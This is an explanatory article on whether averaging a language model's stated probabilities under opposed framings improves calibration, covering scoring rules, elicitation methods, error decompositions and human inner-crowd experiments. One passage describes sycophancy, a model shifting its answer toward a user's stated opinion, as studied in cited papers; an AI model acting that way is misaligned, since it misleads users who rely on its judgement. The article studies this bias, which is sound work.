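# Can averaging a model's answers under opposed framings improve its calibration?

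## What calibration is and what counts as an opposed framing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can attach a probability to an answer, such as an 80% chance that a date is right or a 30% chance that a project will finish on time. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the model is right. Models often state probabilities that are too high, and the probabilities can also change with how a person asks the question. One easy remedy is to ask the question in two opposed ways and average the probabilities.

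In an invented example, a programmer shows a model a patch, a small change to a program that is meant to fix a bug, and asks how likely it is to be correct. The model answers 80%. In a fresh conversation, the programmer asks the same model to find what is wrong with the same patch and then give the probability that it is correct. This time the model answers 40%. Is the average, 60%, a better estimate than either answer?

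One patch cannot settle that. If the patch works, 80% was the closest figure, and if it fails, 40% was, so the average is never the closest on a single patch. The case for averaging has to rest on many patches and a way of scoring the probabilities. The hope is that part of the error reverses when the framing reverses, and so cancels out in the average.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims they give an 80% probability turn out true, and likewise for every other probability. The table shows how three invented forecasters each judged the same ten patches, half of which worked.

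| Patch | Worked? | Sorting forecaster | Flat forecaster | Inflated forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | yes | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | yes | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | no | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | no | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 50% | 75% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
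| **Brier score** | | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts with similar confidence, measures the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share that came true, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The sorting forecaster gave five patches an 80% chance of working, and four worked. It gave the other five a 20% chance, and one worked. Both gaps are zero, so its ECE is zero. The inflated forecaster said 95% where 80% worked and 75% where 20% worked. Its gaps are 15 and 55 points, so its ECE is 35 points.

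The flat forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because it gives every patch the base rate, the overall share of patches that work. But it doesn't help someone decide which patch to check first. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove that any forecaster that always states the model's overall accuracy has no calibration error. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) points out that ECE gives such a forecaster the same score as an oracle that gives 100% to every success and 0% to every failure. ECE can also score a constant forecaster better than one who knows more and reports it truthfully. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a case in which a forecaster who reports the true chance of every event has an ECE of at least one third, while a constant forecast of 50% has an ECE that comes only from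 sampling noise.

The flat forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. The table has 25 such pairs. The sorting forecaster gets 16 right, ties on eight and gets one wrong, which makes 20 out of 25, or 0.80. The flat forecaster ties on every pair and scores 0.50, the same as chance. The inflated forecaster also scores 0.80, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts and so does not detect overconfidence.

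The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination. A forecaster that always states the base rate p scores p(1−p), which is 0.25 here. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use that score as the baseline because a low Brier score is easy to get when nearly everything succeeds or nearly everything fails. The sorting forecaster scores 36% better than the baseline, while the inflated forecaster scores 29% worse despite ordering the patches just as well.

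When all the forecasts in a group are equal, as they are here, the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = p(1−p) + average squared calibration gap − average squared distance of the groups' success rates from the base rate.

For the inflated forecaster that is 0.25 + 0.1625 − 0.09, or about 0.32, where the 0.09 is subtracted for discrimination. The sorting forecaster gets the same deduction and has no calibration penalty.

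Averaging can improve calibration without making the forecasts any better at separating good patches from bad ones. Suppose a harsher prompt lowers every one of the inflated forecasts by 60 points, so that averaging the two sets lowers them by 30, to 65% and 45%. ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.20 and the Brier score from 0.32 to 0.20, but AUROC stays at 0.80. Anyone with a record of past outcomes could have made the same correction by subtracting 30 points from each forecast. A reported improvement in calibration therefore means little without the AUROC.

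ECE has two weaknesses. First, the result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups, a choice that researchers rarely justify, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Second, ECE measures a forecaster's calibration on a particular set of questions, and that calibration may not hold for a subset of them. If patches 1 to 5 were the ones written in Python, the flat forecaster would be 30 points too low on Python. Matta and colleagues stress this point because a good benchmark score does not guarantee good calibration on the narrower set of questions that a particular user brings.

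### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it, and researchers call the result verbalized confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) uses a prompt that shows the model a question with a candidate answer and asks for a whole-number percentage. This method requires only an ordinary chat window, but the numbers tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one model stated 960 probabilities using only eight different values, and 70% of the probabilities were either 5% or 95%.

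A second way to measure confidence uses the probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher asks the model whether an answer is correct, "Yes" or "No", and computes P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the result is 0.75. Many papers call this P(True), and some, including Wang and Stengel-Eskin's, count it as a form of verbalized confidence. A variant in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the values represented by the ten possible first digits of the stated confidence, weighting each value by the probability of its digit. These methods require token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

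The last common way, called self-consistency, is to ask the model the same question many times, with the usual randomness in its output, and take the share of answers that agree as the probability. If 14 of 20 reviews call the patch correct, the probability is 70%. This assumes that variation between a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the world, which can be badly wrong. Ding (2026) analysed 50 answers per question in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

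No method is best in every setting. On short factual questions, Matta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.56 for stated confidence, 0.60 for token probability and 0.83 for the share of 16 samples that agreed. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used eight samples per question on science and engineering tasks and found that stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, scored slightly higher than agreement (0.78 against 0.76). Both studies used a Qwen model of about the same size, so a likely reason for the difference is that the first tested open factual recall and the second used mostly multiple-choice questions.

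The method used to obtain a model's probabilities can even change the direction of a framing error. *Beyond Calibration* tested one model on 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation. Judged by its token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both halves of 196 pairs and "yes" to both halves of only four. Judged by the probabilities it stated, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in ten. A result from averaging one kind of probability across framings may therefore not hold for another kind.

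### Four kinds of opposed framing

Two framings of a question are opposed when they should push the answer in opposite directions. Ordinary paraphrases don't count, though they can also change the answer. Matta and colleagues found that the agreement share shifted by 16 points on average between two wordings of the same fact, which they attributed to drawing fresh samples for each wording. Some of the gap between answers to two opposed prompts will be this kind of noise.

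The literature contains four kinds of opposed framing, illustrated here with invented prompts about the patch.

| Kind | One prompt | The opposed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation | "How likely is it that this patch fixes the bug?" | "How likely is it that this patch does not fix the bug?" |
| First estimate and contrary second | "How likely is it that this patch fixes the bug?" | "Suppose your estimate was wrong. Why might that be? Was it too high or too low? Now give another." |
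| Opposite instructions or roles | "Confirm that this patch is correct, then give the probability that it works." | "Find the bugs in this patch, then give the probability that it works." |
| Opposed users | "I'm sure this patch works. How likely is it that it does?" | "I'm sure this patch is broken. How likely is it that it works?" |

A model's probabilities for a claim and its negation must sum to 100%, and *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) uses this as a test of consistency. If the model gives 80% for "fixes" and 35% for "does not fix", the sum is 115%. To average the two answers, one first subtracts the second from 100%, which gives 65% for "fixes" and an average of 72.5%. This subtraction works only for a true negation, because rival claims can both be false. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that gives 60% to an actor's having been born in 1980 and also 60% to 1990.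 Those figures are inconsistent because they sum to more than 100%, but 10% and 10% could be consistent, since the actor may have been born in another year.

The contrary second estimate comes from psychology. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and estimate again. They called averaging the two estimates dialectical bootstrapping. The instruction asks for a different answer without saying whether it should be higher or lower. A model given this instruction must also see its first answer, whereas the two prompts of every other kind of opposed framing can go into separate conversations, where neither reply affects the other.

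Opposite instructions include the programmer's two requests at the start, and also instructions that differ only in tone, such as "be cautious, do not overclaim" and "be confident, do not hedge". These two kinds deserve separate treatment because a request to look for bugs gives the model something new to do, while an instruction to be cautious does not. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewing agents told to look for bugs took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for agents that simply judged the patch.

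Presenting a question as coming from users with opposite views exploits sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift towards whatever view the user expresses. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measures sycophancy by giving a model the same text with the user's stance reversed, so that only the framing can explain a change in the answer. Such a change may not always be an error. A programmer who is sure that a patch works may have run it, so a model that treated the remark as evidence would be right to shift a little. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) examines this possibility by attributing the same false claim to the user or to some other source. The possibility matters less for averaging, because when one person writes both prompts, neither "I'm sure" carries any evidence. If the two framings shift the answer equally in opposite directions, the average should be close to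 the answer the model would have given with no user's opinion in the prompt.

Negations, opposed users and instructions about tone change only the wording, while the patch and the task stay the same. Requests for a contrary second estimate or a hunt for bugs tell the model to search for different considerations. The distinction is not sharp, because a model that reasons at length before answering may well look for failures when asked for the probability of failure, but it affects what averaging can do. When only the wording differs, the gap between two answers shows how much phrasing sways the model, and averaging can at best remove that effect. When the model has searched for different considerations, its second answer may rest on something the first one missed. If the 40% in the programmer's case came from a real bug that the model found on its second look, 40% is the better-informed figure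 (and perhaps still too high), and averaging it back up to 60% loses some of that information.

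## Which errors an average removes and which it leaves

When the programmer averages 80% and 40%, the opposite parts of the two answers' errors cancel and the shared part remains. How much this helps depends on the size of each part and on what the programmer would have done otherwise, because an average beats an answer picked at random more easily than it beats the better of the two.

### Shared error and framing error

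Let t be the true probability that a patch works, which one can think of as the share that work among all patches like it. Suppose the favourable framing produces the answer t + c + f and the critical framing produces t + c − f. The shared error c is the same under both framings, while the framing error f changes sign, so it cancels in the average:

((t + c + f) + (t + c − f)) / 2 = t + c

Any two answers fit this pattern. The framing error, f, is half the gap between them, and the shared error, c, is the distance from their midpoint to the truth. The programmer can therefore calculate that f is 20 points, but can't calculate c from the two answers alone.

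The squared errors of the two answers are (c + f)² and (c − f)², which have a mean of c² + f². The squared error of the average answer is c². Compared with picking a framing at random, averaging therefore lowers the expected squared error by f², a quarter of the squared gap between the answers. The reduction is a negligible 0.0001 for a 2-point gap and 0.09 for a 60-point gap, which is more than a third of the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% scores.

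Here are two invented cases in which the true probability is 0.70.

| | Answers 0.85 and 0.65 | Answers 0.95 and 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Shared error c | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Framing error f | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Squared errors of the two answers | 0.0225 and 0.0025 | 0.0625 and 0.0225 |
| Mean of those squared errors | 0.0125 | 0.0425 |
| Squared error of the average | 0.0025 | 0.0400 |
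| Gain over a random pick (f²) | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

With answers of 0.85 and 0.65, the average is much more accurate than the higher answer and exactly as accurate as the lower one. With 0.95 and 0.85, both answers are far too high, and the average is less accurate than 0.85. The average is more accurate than both answers only when the framing error is more than twice the shared error.

The gain in the Brier score is also f², or 0.04 in the programmer's case, whether or not the patch works. If the patch works, the programmer's two answers score 0.04 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.20, and the average of 60% scores 0.16. If it fails, the answers score 0.64 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.40, and the average scores 0.36.

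This is a special case of a result from 1995 by Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity decomposition, which *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) sets out for any number of answers:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the answers − mean squared distance of the answers from their average

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that the mean squared error of the answers equals the squared error of their average plus their mean squared difference from that average. Each answer's error is the error of the average plus the answer's difference from the average. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because the differences sum to zero.

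A large gain from averaging can mean just that the individual answers were bad. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, give an example with two groups of estimates, 12, −14 and 3 in one and 0, −2 and 1 in the other, where the true value is zero. Both averages are off by one third, but averaging reduces the mean squared error by about 116 in the first group and by less than 2 in the second.

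More extreme prompts can also inflate the gain from averaging. If stronger wording moves the answers from 0.85 and 0.65 to 0.95 and 0.55, the gain over a random pick rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but the average is still 0.75. A fairer test is to compare the average with the answer to a plainly worded question. If that answer is also 0.75, averaging the two framings has only produced the same result with twice as many queries.

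Opposed framings may also shift the answer by unequal amounts. Suppose the plain question produces 80%, the favourable prompt raises that by 10 points and the critical prompt lowers it by 30. The answers are then 90% and 50%, and their average is 70%, which is 10 points below the plain answer. If the true probability is 70%, the imbalance happens to correct the model's overconfidence. If it is 80%, the imbalance creates an error that the plain question didn't have. So an experiment can show a real improvement from averaging that comes entirely from the critical prompt lowering answers more than the favourable prompt raises them.

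### Why the average beats a random pick but may lose to the better answer

Squared error is convex, so a straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the curve. If the two points represent the two answers, the height of the line's midpoint is the mean of their penalties, and the height of the curve directly below it is the penalty for the averaged answer. The averaged answer's penalty is therefore never larger than the mean of the two penalties, and it is smaller whenever the answers differ. This holds for every question, and so for the Brier score over any set of questions. It does not hold for ECE or AUROC, each of which can be worse for the averaged answers than for either original set.

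*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a lower expected squared error than one member drawn at random, where some members may be more likely to be drawn than others. A crowd can meet this standard and still be quite wrong. In the paper's re-analysis of a study of sports predictions, the participants were systematically biased, and their average still beat the individuals but was not particularly accurate.

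Convexity doesn't guarantee that the average will do as well as the better answer, as the pair 0.95 and 0.85 shows. If the critical framing is more accurate on most patches, averaging its answers with the favourable framing's may make them worse. But the programmer would need a record of outcomes to know which framing is better.

### Random noise and the effective number of answers

A model's output usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce 80% on one run and 72% on the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.

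Suppose the error of a single answer has variance σ² across questions, and the errors of any two answers to the same question have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum of n answers contains n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² [ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models all the agents as behaving identically with probability ρ and otherwise erring independently. Averaging leaves the variance at σ² when they behave identically and reduces it to σ²/n when they err independently. Weighting these two variances by their probabilities gives the formula above.

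If ten answers have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the variance of their mean is 0.82σ², so averaging them removes only 18% of the variance. Averaging two answers removes 10%, and averaging an unlimited number would remove 20%.

Another way to express this is the effective number of independent answers, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), which is the number of independent answers whose mean would have the same variance. For ten answers (n) with a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, it is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. With that correlation, it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.25, however many answers are averaged. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for yes-or-no votes, and the algebra is the same for probabilities. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number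 of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine different models, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) recommends that researchers report the effective number next to the actual one, since they can estimate the correlation from records of which attempts succeeded.

The correlation can also be negative. With two answers and a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the mean is a quarter of σ², the same as with four independent answers. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that a crowd does best when its members' judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, rather than independent. This supports using opposed framings instead of plain repetition, provided that the framings make the errors diverge from one question to the next.

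Variance measures only the spread around the mean error, so it leaves out any error that is the same on every question. Ueda and Nakano's 1996 formula, reproduced in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models* (2023), includes that error as bias. The expected squared error of the mean of n answers is the squared bias, plus the variance divided by n, plus the covariance multiplied by (n−1)/n. The bias term doesn't depend on n, so averaging more answers never reduces it.

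That version of the formula assumes all the answers come from the same distribution, as they do when someone repeats one prompt. Opposed prompts have different biases, which can cancel. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) separates the average bias of an ensemble's members from the bias of their combination. For the two framings, the average squared bias is c² + f², while the squared bias of the combination is c².

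Suppose the programmer can collect ten answers to one question, with a shared error of 0.05, a framing error of 0.10 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging ten answers to the favourable prompt gives an expected squared error of 0.0235, of which 0.0225 comes from bias and 0.001 from noise. Averaging five answers to each prompt reduces the part from bias to 0.0025 and leaves the part from noise at 0.001, for a total of 0.0035. Even a thousand answers to the favourable prompt would leave the error above 0.0225, because repetition reduces only the noise. Ten answers to the critical prompt would also give 0.0035, because in this example their bias happens to be as small as that of the average across both prompts.

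### When the average beats the first answer

A user often already has one answer and wants to know whether to ask for a second and average the two. If the first answer has error e₁ and the second has error e₂, averaging helps when the mean of ((e₁ + e₂)/2)² over many questions is lower than the mean of e₁².

Two quantities determine this. The first, r, is the root-mean-square error of the second answers divided by that of the first answers, so r = 1.5 means that the second answers' root-mean-square error is 50% larger. The other, κ, is the mean of e₁e₂ divided by the product of the two root-mean-square errors. It is a correlation computed without subtracting each set's mean error, so it also counts errors that are the same on every question. For example, if the answers under both framings are always 20 points too high, κ is 1.

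In units of the first answers' mean squared error, the average scores (1 + 2κr + r²)/4. This is below 1 when

r² + 2κr < 3

and solving for r gives the limit √(κ² + 3) − κ.

| Uncentred correlation κ | The average beats the first answer if r is below |
|---|---|
| −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the errors in the two sets of answers are uncorrelated (correlation κ = 0), averaging is more accurate than using the first set alone as long as the second set's root mean squared error is less than 73% higher. That limit falls to 11% when κ is 0.8, and when κ is 1 the second set has to be more accurate than the first. When the two sets are equally accurate, averaging cuts the mean squared error by half if κ is 0 but by only a tenth if κ is 0.8.

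A second answer that fails this test may still deserve some weight. With κ = 0.5 and r = 1.5, a plain average raises the mean squared error by 19%, but giving the second answer a weight of one seventh lowers it by about 4%. A small enough weight lowers the error whenever κr is below 1. Choosing the weight requires estimates of κ and r from past outcomes, and anyone with those outcomes can also recalibrate the answers directly, which may well reduce the error by more than 4%.

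### Bracketing, and the choice between averaging and picking one answer

Psychologists usually explain the benefit of averaging by bracketing, which occurs when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. In an example from Herzog and Hertwig, the true value is 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 miss by 10 and 20, and their average of 115 misses by 15, the same as the expected error from picking one at random. Estimates of 110 and 80 also miss by 10 and 20, but their average of 95 misses by only 5.

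The two framings' answers bracket the truth, meaning they fall on opposite sides of it, when the framing error is larger than the shared error. Under absolute error, the average beats a random pick only if the answers bracket the truth, and otherwise does just as well. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Larrick and Soll point out that averaging must beat the average judge if the two judges' estimates ever bracket the truth, and report that people often wrongly expect it to do no better. Under squared error, the average gains f² even without bracketing, because that measure penalises large errors more heavily.

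For probabilities, the "truth" in this argument has to be the true probability. The outcome is either 1 or 0, and two probabilities can't fall on opposite sides of either. So if the score is a probability's absolute distance from the outcome, averaging the answers never improves on picking one at random.

Bracketing doesn't guarantee that the average beats the first answer. Herzog and Hertwig show that the average is closer to the truth only if the second estimate's error is less than three times the first's when the two lie on opposite sides of the truth, or smaller than the first's when they lie on the same side. With a true value of 100 and a first estimate of 110, a second estimate of 70 gives an average of 90, which is as far off as the first estimate. These are the limits of 3 and 1 in the table above, since κ is either −1 or 1 on a single question. Overshooting is fairly common in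 practice. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) had 285 people make two estimates of quantities such as the brain weights and lifespans of animals. When the two estimates bracketed the truth, the average was closer than the first estimate 70.6% of the time. In the other 29.4% of these cases, the second estimate was so far off on the other side that the first estimate alone would have been better.

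Soll and Larrick's PAR model (2009) compares averaging two sets of answers with choosing one set and using it throughout. PAR stands for probability, accuracy and redundancy. Probability is the chance p of correctly identifying the more accurate set. Accuracy is the ratio A of the larger mean absolute error to the smaller. Redundancy is measured by the bracketing rate, the share of questions on which the two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth. A low rate means high redundancy, because the two answers usually err in the same direction.

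Suppose the better set of answers has a mean absolute error of 1 and the worse set 1.3. Someone who always picks the better set has an error of 1. Someone who picks it 80% of the time has an expected error of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.3, or 1.06. Averaging would have an error of 1.15 if the answers never bracketed the truth, and every bracketed question lowers that. *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) adapts the model to two estimates from one person and reports that, with this ratio of errors, averaging has a lower error than even perfect choice once the bracketing rate reaches about 35%. Averaging beats choosing by coin toss whenever there is any bracketing.

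The programmer's p depends mostly on past results. With a few hundred patches whose outcomes are known, it should be easy to tell which framing is more accurate overall, and averaging is then worthwhile only if bracketing is frequent enough. Without such results, p may be close to 50%, and averaging is the safer policy. The model assumes that the user applies one policy to every question. Herzog and Hertwig note in *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* that someone can beat both policies by recognising when one answer deserves more trust, although people seem to be poor at this. A critical review that names a specific bug may be such a case, since the programmer can check whether the bug exists.

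### Offsets and misconceptions

Shared error can have two causes. One is an offset common to all questions, as when a model is 20 points too confident about every patch. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, random error and a constant bias of this kind, and averaging reduces only the random error. The other cause is a misconception about one question. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a certain library function ignores capitalization. If a patch relies on this function, the model's stated confidence may be 95% when it is asked to confirm the patch and 90% when it is asked to find bugs, because both reviews rely on the same misconception.

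Framing error can be divided in the same way. A harsh prompt may lower every answer by the same amount, or it may lower some much more than others. The table compares how averaging two opposed framings and recalibrating the answers from one framing can affect each kind of error.

| | Same on every question | Different from question to question |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing error** | Averaging or recalibration removes it | Only averaging removes it |
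| **Shared error** | Only recalibration removes it | Neither removes it |

Averaging is most useful against framing errors that vary between questions, because a record of past outcomes is enough to correct an error that is the same on every question.

Fiechter and Kornell's experiments on people show how much an offset can matter. The researchers showed 63 people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds each and asked them to estimate the number, repeating each of six quantities ten times. They measured the error of the average of n estimates as a proportion of the true number, and fitted its square with the curve a/n + b, where a is the part that averaging removes and b is the part that remains. For repeated estimates by one person, a was 0.05 and b was 0.09, so a single estimate was off by about 37% (the square root of 0.14) and the average of unlimited estimates would still be off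 by 30%. Averaging across different people halved b to 0.045, presumably because some people's offsets cancelled others'.

Another 62 people first did 12 practice rounds, learning the correct number after each guess. Their first estimates had about a fifth of the earlier group's squared error, so the feedback reduced error more than any amount of repetition could have.

Feedback of this kind works less well against misconceptions. Suppose a model gives 100 patches a 95% chance of working. Twenty of them rest on misconceptions and fail, while 76 of the other 80 work. Since 76% of the patches worked, recalibration lowers all 100 forecasts to 76%. The forecasts are now calibrated, but the 20 bad patches still have the same probability as the 80 mostly good ones, so the programmer still can't tell which to check. Averaging with a critical review would separate the two groups only if the probability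 fell more for the 20 than for the 80 under that review. To achieve this, the model would have to find evidence that doesn't depend on the misconception behind the patch.

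## Averaging repeated estimates from one person

The simplest way to get a second answer from someone is to repeat the question. Because the wording is the same, averaging the two answers can reduce noise but not framing error. Experiments of this kind set a baseline for opposed framings, which are worth using only if they do better than repetition.

### An immediate second guess and one three weeks later

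The best-known experiment is in Vul and Pashler's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked people eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30% at the time). They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess at each question. One group guessed again immediately and another three weeks later.

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium in a preregistered study, *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). They also compiled results from two other studies in which people made their second guess immediately, Hourihan and Benjamin's *Smaller Is Better* (2010) and unpublished data from Banker and McCoy. The table gives the mean squared errors in squared percentage points. The last column gives the uncentred error correlation κ, which follows from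 the three errors.

| Study | Second guess | People | First | Second | Average | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Vul and Pashler | after 3 weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
| Hourihan and Benjamin | immediate | 170 | 502 | 565 | 484 | 0.82 |
| Banker and McCoy | immediate | 201 | 463 | 509 | 452 | 0.86 |
| Steegen and colleagues | immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
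| Steegen and colleagues | after 3 weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

The average was more accurate than the first guess in all six groups, although the difference in Banker and McCoy's data could be due to chance. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, the average had 8% lower squared error than the first guess when people made the second guess immediately, and 18% lower when they made it three weeks later.

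A second person would have helped much more. Vul and Pashler calculated how many different people's guesses you would have to average to match two guesses from one person. Rauhut and Lorenz (2011), in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*, give the results as 1.11 people when the second guess is immediate and 1.32 when it comes three weeks later. So asking yourself again helps about a ninth as much as asking someone else if you do it immediately, and about a third as much if you wait.

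### Guesses as samples of what a person believes

Vul and Pashler concluded that each guess is a sample from a range of values the person finds plausible. Someone who thinks the airport figure is probably between 20% and 50% might say 42% today and 29% next month. If the first guess comes from the high end of the range, the second will probably be lower, and the average will be closer to the middle.

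On this account, delay helps because people forget. Someone who has just said 42% still remembers the number and the facts behind it, so the second guess relies on mostly the same facts. After three weeks, other facts may come to mind. Herzog and Hertwig cite two findings that fit. Hourihan and Benjamin found larger gains among people with lower working memory spans, who presumably draw on fewer facts for each guess and so repeat fewer of them. In the 1930s, Stroop had people rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, some of them up to 50 times. They could not remember their earlier rankings, and averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging different people's.

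The direct evidence on delay is mixed. Steegen and colleagues found almost the same gain over the first guess with a three-week delay (50) as without one (48). The errors were less alike after the delay, with κ falling from 0.80 to 0.69, but the second guesses were also worse relative to the first. If they had been as accurate relative to the first guesses as the immediate ones were, the gain would have been about 70. Delay was also not the only difference between the groups, since one answered in a laboratory and the other online.

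Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, found no extra benefit from delay on a different task. Participants rated whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person, on a scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and took the test three times. Averaging two ratings of each pair improved AUROC, and averaging three improved it further, but spreading the tests over three weeks did no better than doing them in one session. Because the 80 pairs showed strangers and came in random order, people may have forgotten most of their ratings within the hour, in which case a delay would add little. These ratings resemble stated probabilities more than guesses about airports do, though the experiment measured how well people told matches from mismatches, not calibration.

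### The casino contests

The largest study of delay, *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), uses contests that the Dutch chain Holland Casino held in the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a transparent container, and the closest guesses shared €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem analysed all the entries, almost 1.2 million guesses in total. Each year 155,000 to 164,000 players took part, and about 60,000 of them guessed more than once.

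Most guesses were far off, typically by a factor of about six, so the researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where half the true number is as bad as double. In 2013 the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for their average. The average had 21% less error than the first guess that year, 19% less in 2014 and 14% less in 2015. Part of this improvement came from the second guesses being better, perhaps because players had thought of a better method or talked to other visitors. The average also had about 10% less error than the second guess alone in each year.

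Players could enter up to five guesses at once or come back weeks later. When a player entered two guesses together, the guesses had a correlation above 0.8 and fell on opposite sides of the true value about 15% of the time. When the guesses were more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and they fell on opposite sides more than 25% of the time. The gain from averaging the two guesses, compared with picking one at random, rose from 16–18% to about 30%.

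This pattern appeared in all three years, so it is probably not due to chance. But the players chose when to guess, and those who came back after five weeks may have differed from those who entered everything at once. They also had five weeks to hear other people's guesses, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of delay.

### The limit of an inner crowd

Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error of a guess into three parts. The first, μ, is an error common to everyone, the second is a personal offset with variance τ² across people, and the third is noise with variance σ², which changes each time a person guesses. The expected squared error of the average of T different people's guesses is

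μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

while unlimited guesses from one person bring it down only to

μ² + τ²

because averaging a person's guesses removes the noise and leaves the offset. The two are equal when T = 1 + σ²/τ². This is the number of different people that an unlimited inner crowd is worth, and it is the same as the ceiling of 1/ρ on the effective number of answers, where ρ is the correlation between one person's guesses.

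| One person's guesses | Different people needed to match them |
|---|---|
| Two, one immediately after the other (Vul and Pashler) | 1.11 |
| Two, three weeks apart (Vul and Pashler) | 1.32 |
| Unlimited, in one session (Rauhut and Lorenz) | 1.28 |
| Unlimited, casino, with learning removed | 1.46–1.57 |
| Unlimited, casino, in the order players made them | 1.59–2.06 |
| Unlimited, casino, typically more than six days apart | 1.94–2.48 |
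| Unlimited, casino, with the longest possible delays | 1.75–1.99 |

Later guesses tended to be better, so the researchers averaged each player's guesses in random order to remove the effect of learning. The result of about 1.5 people means that the personal offsets had about twice the variance of the noise. Even unlimited guessing by one person would therefore remove only about a third of the variance that averaging many different people would remove. The last row comes from a model in which the extra similarity between guesses a person makes close together in time halves about every eight days. Its result agrees with the correlation of about 0.5 between guesses made weeks apart, since 1/0.5 is 2.

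Averaging over either kind of crowd cannot remove the common error μ. In 2015 the container held 22,186 objects, and the geometric mean (the average on the logarithmic scale) of all 407,622 guesses was 41,278, or 86% too high. The common error was much smaller in 2013, when the geometric mean was 19% too low, but nobody could have told from the guesses alone which year's error was larger.

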